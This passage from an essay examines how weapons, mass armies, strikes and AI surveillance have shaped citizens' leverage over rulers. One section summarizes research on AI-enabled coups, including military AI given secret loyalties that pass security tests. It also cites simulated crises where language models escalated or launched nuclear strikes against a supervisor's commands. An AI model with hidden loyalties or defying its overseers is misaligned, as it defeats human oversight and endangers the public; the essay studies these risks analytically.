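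Andreski thought that weapons largely determined the ratio. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023* summarizes his view that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible and so pushed rulers toward granting political rights, and that tanks and aircraft later weakened this pressure. But he also held, according to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), that growing armed forces tend to make a society more hierarchical, and that organized troops had gained such an advantage over unarmed civilians that oppressing them was becoming fairly easy.

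The ratio counts volunteers and men forced into service equally, although only the volunteers could have bargained before joining. A high ratio therefore shows that a ruler needs many people, which is one part of leverage, but it doesn't show whether they can withhold their service.

### Railways and cruise missiles

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) measured the ratio for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their data cover 443 cases of a great power at war in a given year.

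| Century | Average army in war years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew for three centuries, but until the twentieth century they grew about as fast as the population. Onorato and colleagues found a general jump in army size after 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war. From then on, armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. The study found no such jump after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army when it called the whole nation to arms in 1793.

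Their explanation is that trains could feed millions of men in one place. Before railways, soldiers could walk to a battle, but somebody had to carry their supplies, and an army that lived off the land soon stripped it bare. Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Each additional thousand kilometers of track is associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Research on railway ownership suggests this is not because governments that wanted big armies built more track. Governments that felt threatened tended to nationalize their railways, and nationalized networks then grew more slowly.

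After 1970 the share of the population in uniform fell back by about 2 percentage points. Onorato and colleagues link this to precise long-range weapons, and find that the share of the population mobilized was 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points lower in great powers with cruise missiles. This half of the argument is weaker because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and acquired nuclear weapons and cruise missiles within the same few decades. The results also change materially when both world wars are left out of the data, which is a problem for a theory about mass armies in general.

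Onorato and colleagues found that democratic great powers mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other great powers did. That fits the idea that rulers granted rights in exchange for military service, but it could also mean that countries that were already democratic found soldiers easier to raise.

### Taxing the rich to pay for the war

Governments can also compensate the people who fight by taxing those who stay at home. Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mass mobilization led to demands for higher taxes on the wealthy, and that scholars have given too much credit for these taxes to elections and workers' parties. Supporters of the taxes argued that a state that conscripted poor men's labor should also conscript rich men's money. The top income tax rate in the United States rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918.

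Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar result using long records of top tax rates in OECD countries. In her abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), she defines a mass mobilization war as one in which more than 2 percent of the population served. She found that these wars made taxes substantially more progressive and that the change outlasted the fighting. She attributes progressive taxation to war, not democracy.

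In *War, inequality, and taxation*, which uses data on up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) find that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The rich expect to lose property in a war, so they ask for lower taxes just when the poor ask for higher taxes on the rich. A ruler's need for soldiers gave the poor a claim to this money, but they still had to win a political fight to get it.

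Welfare is a more ambiguous reward, because a state can look after people whose bodies it needs without giving them any say in government. Some early social policy came from generals who wanted healthier recruits. In 1828 a Prussian general complained that child labor in the textile mills was reducing the number of fit soldiers from the Rhineland, and Prussia later banned factory work for young children. In Japan, 40 percent of young men failed the army's medical examination in 1935. The army then proposed a ministry of health, and within a few years the government created a welfare ministry and adopted national health insurance, even as Japan was becoming less democratic.

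In 1916 Germany came closer to a bargain. A new law required men between 17 and 60 to work for the war effort, but it also gave workers' committees in large firms legal standing and for the first time treated trade unions as partners. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had concluded that Germany could not win the war over the opposition of its own working class.

### Conscripts who could not vote

If states granted the vote in exchange for military service, the vote should have followed soon after universal conscription. The table's conscription dates come from Onorato and colleagues, who call conscription universal once the rich can no longer use their property or pay a substitute to avoid service.

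| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for all or nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia/Germany | 1813 | 1871 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |

Britain and Italy fit the pattern well. In four of the other countries, military service preceded the vote for all men by 39 to 58 years, and armies of riflemen fought several major wars in the meantime. Even the German vote of 1871 was for a parliament that could not dismiss the government. In France, all men got the vote first, and for more than twenty years afterward rich men could still pay poorer men to serve in their place.

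Twentieth-century dictators raised even larger armies. More than 30 million people served in the Soviet military during the Second World War, but Stalin did not hold free elections afterward. North Korea has about a million soldiers, many of whom serve for most of their twenties. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but in much of the South they could not vote until 1965. Women mostly won the vote without serving as soldiers, and in New Zealand they had it by 1893.

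These cases show that mass armies are neither sufficient nor necessary for political rights. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that a large war gives people a chance to bargain if they already have parties, unions or newspapers to do it with. People in Britain had all three in 1918, but Stalin's soldiers had none and were watched by the secret police.

### Autocrats with modern weapons

The political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender asked what happened where rulers acquired industrial-age weapons without an industrial economy. They recorded when every independent country adopted each of 29 weapons between 1820 and 2010, from breech-loading rifles to combat helicopters. A poor country can buy tanks it cannot build, so its economy can be centuries behind western Europe's while its arsenal is only a few decades behind.

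According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, the autocracies with the most advanced weapons are about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democracies in a given year than those with the least advanced. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender describe the gap as a ratio, reporting that among autocracies of similar income, those with better weapons than the median are half as likely to democratize. If the yearly chance were 2.6 percent for one dictatorship and 1.3 percent for another, the first would have a 41 percent chance of becoming a democracy over twenty years and the second 23 percent.

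They give two reasons. First, modern weapons let a small loyal force defeat a large crowd, and popular uprisings contributed to two in three of the successful democratizations in their data. Second, modern weapons made the mass army obsolete, so rulers no longer had to trade representation for conscripts. Another of their studies, described in The Journal of Politics Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, found that countries whose weapons were ahead of their economies had less democracy, more repression and more corrupt officials.

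Dictators who fear a revolt may buy more weapons, which would produce the same pattern with the cause reversed. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's arsenal from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to nearby ones, and used the prediction in place of the ruler's own choices. This works only if a neighbor's weapons affect a country's politics through the arms trade alone. But a country surrounded by well-armed dictatorships also has few democratic neighbors, which could affect its politics too. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) repeated the analysis for 169 countries in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. The main results held when they gave less weight to old weapons and when they left out any single country, decade or region. But when they reshuffled the data to see how often chance would produce such patterns, they found that the prediction was also related to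 trade, national income and war, so it may reflect more than weapons.

The study offers stronger evidence that better weapons help autocrats than that conscription once restrained them, since tanks can protect a dictator from a crowd whether or not he ever needed a mass army.

### The Mamluks

Many premodern Muslim rulers imported soldiers to avoid depending on their own subjects to fight. These soldiers, called Mamluks, began as boys whom slave traders bought outside the Muslim world, at first mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Their owner converted them to Islam, trained them for years as cavalry and usually freed them when they were ready to serve. They had no relatives or land in the country and owed their position to the man who had bought them. Petry (2008), in *The Bahrī Mamlūk sultanate, 1250–1390*, writes that the institution was prominent in nearly all Islamic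 societies for a thousand years.

In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) argue that this choice of army had lasting political effects. They compared how long rulers stayed on the throne in western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but after that European kings lasted increasingly longer than Islamic rulers. Between 1250 and 1382, for example, Egypt had about two dozen rulers and England had five.

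In a passage quoted by the economist Chris Blattman, Blaydes and Chaney write that European kings after the fall of Rome could not afford to hire foreign armies, so they relied on landed nobles, who became a warrior class. When a king abused his power, these barons could force him to accept limits. Sultans had inherited more capable bureaucracies, which could raise the money to buy soldiers. An earlier version of the paper says that dependence on mamluks limited the bargaining strength of local notables. A king who had settled with his barons was also safer, because they had less reason to overthrow him and more to lose if someone else did.

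However, long reigns are an indirect measure of limits on a ruler, and they have other possible causes. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found in 2014 that European monarchs were much less likely to lose the throne where the eldest son inherited it, since everybody knew who came next. Boucoyannis's evidence that English kings confiscated land from a large share of their nobles also suggests that a king could need the nobility and still dominate it. The people who gained from feudal armies were barons, and the comparison is of little use for understanding peasants, who had no political rights in either region.

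The fate of the sultans is less open to dispute. Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt in the 1240s, bought mamluks in large numbers because he distrusted his other troops. He died in 1249, during a French invasion, and within months his mamluks had murdered his son and heir. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, took the throne and then married a mamluk commander named Aybak. She had Aybak strangled in 1257. According to a textbook from UEN Pressbooks, Qutuz, another leading mamluk, arrested her and two years later deposed Aybak's teenage son, arguing that Egypt needed a stronger ruler against the Mongols. Qutuz beat the Mongols in 1260, and fellow mamluks killed him on the way home. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

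Earlier rulers had faced the same danger when they bought outsiders as soldiers, which freed them from local nobles but made them dependent on the soldiers. In 861 the Turkish guards of the caliph al-Mutawakkil murdered him, and over the next nine years soldiers installed and removed four more caliphs.

The mamluks also did not remain outsiders. A mamluk's sons were freeborn Muslims and could not normally follow him into the elite, so he looked for other ways to provide for them. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes 2018) shows that land shifted away from temporary, revocable grants over the sultanate's two and a half centuries. The people who build and update automated weapons also have children to provide for, though the weapons themselves do not. If those people can take control of the weapons, a ruler who buys a robot army faces the same problem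 as al-Salih.

### What drones have changed in Ukraine

Stasavage and Scheve expected future wars to be fought with drones and professional soldiers instead of mass armies. In the Stanford News interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, they concluded that top tax rates would not return to their postwar heights. However, the war that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine has involved both drones and a mass army.

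President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine's armed forces numbered 880,000. Perhaps 30 million people lived in government-held territory, which gives a participation ratio of about 3 percent, close to the twentieth-century average for great powers at war and above Londoño Vélez's threshold. By then Ukraine was making more than a million small attack drones a year, and by most estimates drones were causing well over half the casualties on both sides.

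Drones reduced the number of soldiers at the very front. They made it so dangerous to move within ten kilometers or more of the enemy that both armies spread out, and two or three Ukrainians might hold a position that would once have needed a platoon. Ukraine's lines were also thin partly because it was desperately short of infantry. Drones covered the gaps imperfectly. In August 2025, small groups of Russian soldiers slipped between Ukrainian positions near Dobropillia and got more than ten kilometers behind the line before Ukrainian troops stopped them.

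Ground robots have taken over some of the most dangerous work, mainly carrying ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with only ground robots and flying drones. A year later Ukraine's Third Army Corps reported that one robot with a machine gun had helped hold a position for 45 days, though soldiers had to reload and service it about every two days.

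Drones mostly move people from the trenches to jobs further back. A small attack drone's crew commonly includes a pilot, a navigator and someone to prepare the explosives. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases on June 1, 2025 with 117 drones hidden in trucks, each drone had its own pilot, according to Zelensky. Behind the crews are mechanics, drivers, air-defense gunners and people who rewrite software when the enemy changes its jamming. Hundreds of companies build the drones, largely from Chinese parts. By 2025, Ukraine's government had exempted more than a million workers from the draft because the economy or the arms industry needed them.

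AI could cut the number of drone pilots. Some drones already lock onto a target that a person has picked and fly the last stretch themselves, which defeats jamming. If 100,000 of Ukraine's 880,000 soldiers served in drone crews and software did the work of 95 percent of those crew members, the armed forces would shrink by 11 percent. Shrinking them much further would require machines that drive trucks, repair one another, evacuate the wounded and hold ground for months, all under fire. Robots in Ukraine had begun to do only some of this.

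Ukraine's need for soldiers gave ordinary people some leverage, though less than the theory might suggest. In April 2024 the government lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25. It then resisted American pressure to lower it to 18, partly because the country has so few young men and partly because the change would have been very unpopular. In February 2025 it offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 a million hryvnias, about $24,000, for a year's service, but only about 500 signed up in the first two months. In January 2026 the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for two million men who had avoided the draft.

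But Ukraine's soldiers lost their most important collective demand when parliament removed a clause from the 2024 mobilization law that would have let them go home after 36 months. Martial law postponed elections and kept most men of fighting age from leaving the country. Taxes followed the predicted pattern only in part. Parliament taxed bank profits at 50 percent, but it also raised a flat levy on incomes from 1.5 to 5 percent, and foreign aid paid for much of the civilian budget. When parliament curbed two anti-corruption agencies in July 2025, people protested, including some veterans, and parliament reversed itself nine days later. The European Union had also threatened to withhold money, so it is unclear how much the protesters could have won alone.

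Russia used money to recruit soldiers and did not grant political rights in return. After President Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of men fled abroad. For the next few years he avoided another call-up on that scale and relied on volunteers, many from poor regions, where signing bonuses could exceed several years' wages. He also used convicts and, from late 2024, more than 10,000 North Korean troops. Oil and gas income helped to pay for these forces. Many of the convicts fought for Wagner, a private company whose troops seized a military headquarters in Rostov in June 2023 and drove toward Moscow before turning back. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in a plane crash two months later.

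Cheap drones might also arm a ruler's opponents. A basic attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, and George Orwell, whom Hariri and Wingender quote, thought that expensive weapons favor despots while cheap, simple ones give common people a chance. Rebels in Myanmar used commercial drones very effectively in 2023, but their advantage shrank after the army bought its own drones and jammers from abroad. In Syria, rebels with homemade drones helped overthrow Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, after his unpaid and exhausted conscripts had largely stopped fighting for him.

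In a country facing an invasion, AI has so far moved people away from the front faster than it has reduced the number needed for the war. The kinds of people a government needs may change sooner than the total number. Almost any family can supply a replacement infantryman, but only a few thousand engineers understand the guidance software. Those engineers can bargain for high pay and a draft exemption without asking for anything for the infantry.

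## Refusal of orders and automated repression

A soldier who would defend the border may refuse an order to shoot at a crowd that includes his neighbors, and such refusals have ended a number of dictatorships. Automated force might leave only a few technicians who could refuse, or nobody, but a ruler would first have to replace people who do several quite different jobs.

### The people a crackdown needs

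To suppress opposition, a ruler has to find his opponents, decide to act against them, get somebody to carry out the order and then hold the territory where they live.

Finding a regime's opponents used to take a large staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Informers could ask for favors, invent reports or stop talking, and an officer could leave a friend's name out of the files. Finding opponents is the easiest part of repression for AI to take over, because software can already match faces, transcribe calls and work out who knows whom.

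Rulers use force through officials who may not want the blame for it. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen waited for instructions. The acting local party leader, Helmut Hackenberg, could not get a clear answer from Berlin and told the forces to hold back. He disobeyed no order, but he would not take responsibility for a massacre. Officials in his position can also ask for promotion or immunity before they sign an order. An AI system could draw up the plan, and the prospect of a future trial would not deter it. The ruler would then have to give the order himself or set the rules the machines followed.

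Carrying out the order takes the most people. As David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, force alone cannot make the army obey. One person's refusal usually achieves little. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison for five years, other officers led his troops into the city, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Soldiers have leverage when many refuse at once, so each has to guess what the others will do. Armed drones could already replace some of the men who shoot into a crowd, but arresting someone in a fourth-floor apartment or guarding a thousand prisoners is much harder for a machine.

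Afterward the ruler has to keep control of the place. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 residents as a common minimum, which would mean 100,000 for a city of five million. They live among the residents for months, and they can take bribes or ignore what they see. Cameras and drones could do much of their patrolling. But a city also needs electricians, clerks and bus drivers, and the ruler can do without their cooperation only if he has automated their work too.

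### When soldiers change sides

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, the study covered 323 campaigns, and Chenoweth had expected violence to work better.

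Stephan and Chenoweth attribute part of the difference to how security forces behave. Soldiers under fire have a reason to stay together, and anyone who surrenders to rebels risks torture or death. Changing sides is safer when the people they face are unarmed, and soldiers then have more reason to fear the personal and political consequences of shooting. Killing unarmed people can also bring more of the public into the streets and lead foreign governments to impose sanctions.

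The Philippines shows how one refusal can lead to others. In February 1986 President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory over Corazon Aquino in a fraudulent election. Marcos found out that his defense minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, was plotting a coup with a group of officers. On February 22 Enrile and General Fidel Ramos, the deputy chief of the armed forces, barricaded themselves in two Manila military camps with a few hundred men. Marcos had more than enough troops to crush them that night. Then Cardinal Jaime Sin went on a Catholic radio station and asked people to protect the rebels, and hundreds of thousands filled the avenue between the camps.

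The next afternoon a column of marines in armored vehicles met people kneeling in the road, some of them nuns, and turned back. On the morning of February 24 a helicopter unit with orders to attack one of the camps landed inside it and joined the rebels. A marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, received repeated orders to shell the camp. He answered that he was still positioning his guns, and later withdrew. Marcos left the country on an American aircraft the following day.

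The crowd made it harder for soldiers to obey, and each unit that disobeyed showed the next that it could do the same. Without the crowd, the rebels would probably have died, and loyal officers might have used artillery against the crowd. But Marcos also hesitated. On television that morning he told his chief of staff not to shoot at the crowd, and Washington was pressing him to step down. Not all the officers who saved the uprising were democrats, and some later tried several times to overthrow Aquino.

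In Bahrain, a larger share of the population protested, but the protests failed. In February 2011 demonstrators occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama, to demand an elected government. At the peak, more than 100,000 people marched, about one in six of the country's citizens. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, whom the Sunni ruling family had largely kept out of the army and police while recruiting Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. Few soldiers or police had relatives in the crowd, and the foreigners among them owed their jobs and often their citizenship to the king.

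On March 14 about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived to guard important sites, which freed Bahraini forces for the crackdown. Two days later those forces cleared the roundabout with tanks and helicopters, and soon afterward the government demolished the monument at its center. Unions called a general strike, and employers dismissed more than 4,000 people. The government could withstand the disruption because most of its revenue came from oil, much of it from a field that Saudi Arabia operates.

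Bahrain's rulers had relied on outsiders, as the sultans did with the Mamluks. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026) describes empires using the same strategy when they recruited police from a different ethnic group, and suggests that autonomous weapons would make it possible on any scale. Robots have no relatives among the protesters and would not need citizenship or pensions.

Even without robots, governments have become better at surviving protest. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a government or win independence. In the 1990s, 65 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but since 2010 fewer than 34 percent have. The success rate of armed campaigns fell to 8 percent. Nonviolent campaigns became less successful as they became more common, with 96 new ones in the 2010s compared with 60 in the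 decade before.

Chenoweth thinks the movements themselves are mostly responsible. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent after 2010. Recent movements have also relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes, which disrupt more. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth finds less support in the historical record for this explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because if people stay home for fear that the police will identify them, better policing will appear in the data as a smaller movement.

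The success rates also overstate what protest can do by itself, because people are more willing to join when a government already looks weak. Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns keep their advantage after controlling for regime type, military capacity and level of repression, but no dataset records whether military officers already wanted to stop supporting the government.

Soldiers still bring governments down by refusing orders. In August 2024, after weeks of killings, Bangladesh's generals decided that their troops would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India the next day.

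### What loyal police cost

Even when security forces obey, they may neglect their work or use their position against the ruler. In *Preventive Repression* (2019), the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski modeled a ruler who relies on a security agency to stop opponents from organizing. The agency can use its influence to take a larger share of the benefits of power at his expense, which they call politics, or make money on the side without taking any from him, which they call corruption. They found that the ruler and the agency are both better off, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when politics is the agency's only option.

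A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler, who has a 90 percent chance of surviving if his security chief works hard and a 60 percent chance otherwise. The chief gets a share of the 100 only if the ruler survives, and he would give up 5 to avoid hard work. A share of 17 is just enough to make him work hard, because he gets 10.3 on average if he does (0.9 × 17 − 5) and 10.2 if he doesn't (0.6 × 17). The ruler then gets 74.7 on average (0.9 × 83).

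Now suppose that a chief who neglects his work can make 6 by selling protection to smugglers, whether or not the ruler survives. The ruler would have to offer about 37 to keep him working, which would leave the ruler with 57 on average. Offering nothing leaves the ruler with 60 on average, so he offers nothing. The chief then gets 6, less than he had when he was honest, and the ruler's chance of surviving falls to 60 percent.

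A machine that did the chief's job equally well would take no share, so the ruler could expect 90 minus its price. The ruler would gain by replacing an honest chief if the machine cost less than about 15, and by replacing the corrupt one if it cost less than 30. Rulers with the most corrupt police therefore have the strongest reason to automate them, although those police may choose the supplier and take a cut of the contract.

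### What facial recognition has done for Chinese police

China provides the best evidence so far on whether AI helps a government prevent unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. It matches these to government purchases by place and date. Among nearly three million contracts, it identifies 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

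Police bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centered on a city) rose by one standard deviation, facial recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which police cannot control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a protest also happens in a given city. The economists tested whether weather that normally favors unrest led to less of it where police already had more AI.

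Favorable weather raised unrest less where the police had more AI. In a quarter when the weather was one standard deviation more favorable than usual, unrest rose by about 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, and by about 0.69, a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation larger. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect of police AI did not come simply from having a modern local government. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect of the weather, but cameras and AI together cut it by more than half.

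These results have wide margins of error, and they apply to unrest that depends on the weather, which may be easier to stop than a determined movement. In ordinary weather, more police AI made almost no difference to the amount of unrest. The data come from news reports, so a local government that became better at hiding protests could appear to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues consider this unlikely because they found similar results for types of unrest that censors probably treat differently. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

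A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of new hires worked at desks. The software seems to have replaced some patrols and created work for people who could interpret its results. It could identify a protester by face, but an officer still had to go to the person's home.

That officer has an easier job than Colonel Balbas had. Questioning one frightened student at midnight takes little courage and no artillery, and no one is kneeling in the road. If surveillance lets police detain organizers before a crowd forms, the ruler may never have to give the kind of order that soldiers refuse. Surveillance therefore weakens soldiers' leverage even when all soldiers and police are still human.

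Digital surveillance has not made protest useless. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions, and police used phone data to trace many of them. Within two weeks the government had abandoned most of the restrictions. The protests were probably only one reason, since the virus was already spreading out of control.

Repression also helped the companies that supplied its tools. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, facial-recognition firms had produced about 49 percent more software than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so a ruler without a technology industry can buy their products.

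### Coups without soldiers

A coup also depends on people who might refuse orders. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces there, later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, but Kwak did not do it. The 190 lawmakers inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and the troops left.

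Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later obey him instead of the government. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan, hack and design weapons until the group was strong enough to take over. Neither the head of the company nor the small group would need to command an army at the start.

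Drones could help a president overcome soldiers' refusal to follow orders long before armies run without people. Suppose he has 1,000 soldiers and needs 600 of them to seize a parliament. He fails if 401 refuse. If drones reduce the number he needs to 50, 951 would have to refuse to stop him, and he can choose the 50 most devoted to him in advance. But each of those 50 would also have far more leverage than one infantryman in a battalion.

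The argument about full replacement also depends on a government handing most of its armed force to machines before anyone notices the danger. No army is close to doing that, and the war in Ukraine has shown that even a drone force needs many people. To build secret loyalties into military AI, a developer would have to deceive military testers and deceive or recruit some of its own engineers. Yet coups in poor countries have sometimes succeeded with a few hundred men because everyone else waited to see who would win. So a small automated force might not have to defeat an army if it could take the capital before the generals agreed on a response.

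A ruler who relies on automated force also needs the machines to follow orders. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that someone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI completely, since he could not easily use people to control it, and might find that he had given power to the machines. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as other AI. They cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In one study, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In another, some of the twelve models tested launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. These were role-playing exercises with older models, but several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents doing real work had departed from their instructions.

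Unreliable machines might deter a cautious plotter, but they would not protect people as Kwak did. He refused an order because of what it would do, whereas a faulty machine might fail to carry out either an order to shoot or an order to stop shooting. Machines could take over his role only if their developers built them to refuse unlawful orders.

### Whether machines could hold a hostile country

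*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* set off a long argument among its readers about the last step of repression. The essay argues that rifles helped democracy, much as Andreski did, and suggests that mass-produced smart weapons may reverse the effect. States could then build weapons without popular support, use robots that follow orders soldiers would balk at, find and kill dissenters cheaply, and easily ignore mass protests.

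One critic replied that holding territory is now harder than winning battles, both for a conqueror and for a government at war with its own people, because guerrillas can make holding it ruinously expensive. The critic added that a modern economy produces little for a ruler whom people consider illegitimate, and that robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people that a ruler is legitimate. Another reader answered that if robots can guard the mines and make more robots, the ruler doesn't need to persuade anyone.

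The critic doubted that any number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Another participant pointed out that the two sides then agreed about how occupation works but differed over whether rulers would go that far.

That willingness depends partly on what the ruler would lose. Suppose a province produces 100 a year for him, 90 from the residents' work and 10 from a mine and its machines, and automation reverses these proportions. Suppose also that granting the residents' demands costs him 20, and that ruling them by terror halves what their work produces and, because they sabotage the machines, what the machines produce too.

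| What the ruler does | What he keeps now | What he keeps after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Grants the demands | 80 | 80 |
| Rules by terror | 50 | 50 |
| Expels the residents | 10 | 90 |

Before automation, concessions are easily the best choice. Afterward, expulsion brings the ruler more than concessions, unless it costs him over 10 in fighting, sanctions or the loss of his own supporters. If robot guards limited the damage to a tenth of the machines' output, terror would bring in 86, also more than concessions.

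The residents' leverage changes in the example too. Before automation they can withhold 90 by refusing to work. Afterward a strike deprives the ruler of only 10, but sabotage can deprive him of 45. The critic's case for legitimacy therefore still partly holds in an automated economy, as long as pipelines, power lines and data centers remain easy to damage. A ruler who only wants a resource that the other side can destroy usually does better to negotiate, as another reader argued. But a strike needs most of the workforce, while a few people can carry out sabotage, and they may not represent anyone else. Sabotage also gives the ruler a reason to get rid of the residents that he would not have if they merely stopped working.

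Other readers thought occupation had become less important because recent wars aim to destroy an enemy's missiles, factories and air defenses. That may be true of wars between states, but a ruler whose opponents live in his own capital still has to control the city after bombing it. The critic guessed that governments lose such internal struggles 5 to 20 percent of the time, and argued that this risk keeps them from simply shooting protesters. In Chenoweth's figures, the recent risk from armed campaigns is 8 percent, which is within that range, but the risk from nonviolent campaigns is well above it.

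Rulers have sometimes wanted land without the people on it. In February 1944 Stalin deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush from the North Caucasus to Central Asia in about a week, accusing them of collaborating with Germany. Many died on the way or in the first winters. Stalin valued the oil industry around Grozny, but most of its workers were Russian, so he could remove the Chechens and keep the oil. The operation took about 100,000 troops, roughly one for every five people deported.

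## Work, strikes and the vote

Workers whose absence would stop production are harder to get rid of than the Chechens were. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, strikes helped many of them win shorter hours, pensions and the vote. The power of a strike depends partly on how many people join it and whether employers and governments can manage without them.

### Coal miners and oil pipelines

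The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon democracy* (2009) that coal put workers in an unusually good position to strike. By the end of the nineteenth century, industrial countries got much of their energy from a few coalfields, and a few railways and canals carried the coal to factories, ports and power stations. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could therefore stop nearly everyone else's work. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average worker in major industries. They usually worked in pairs in underground chambers where no foreman could watch them, and they often struck to defend this independence against machines and longer hours.

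In 1889 a wave of miners' strikes shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into dropping Bismarck's hard line and supporting labor reforms. After the massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, the Rockefeller family, which owned the mines, hired the economist Mackenzie King to find a better way of managing workers. King warned that closing the mines and railways would paralyze a country "more effectively than any blockade in time of war." He later became prime minister of Canada and the architect of its welfare state.

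Producing the same amount of energy takes fewer workers with oil than with coal, because underground pressure pushes oil to the surface. Those workers stay above ground, where managers can see them. Pipelines and pumps replace railwaymen, and a tanker can change its destination at sea, so if a strike closes one oil field, the company can ship from another. Mitchell compares the oil network to an electrical grid, where the flow can switch paths, whereas coal had to move through a single main channel. After the Second World War, American planners promoted Europe's switch from coal to oil partly to weaken its miners.

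Oil has bottlenecks too. In 1948 Iraqi workers shut down K3, a pumping station that stood where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided and supplied gasoline to the other stations. The company surrounded them with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. After two weeks the strikers set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but police trapped them at Fallujah and sent their leaders to prison. In 1956 Saudi oil workers held a general strike, and their demands included a constitution. The government imprisoned or deported their leaders. So even workers who can stop production may get nothing if the government is willing to use enough force.

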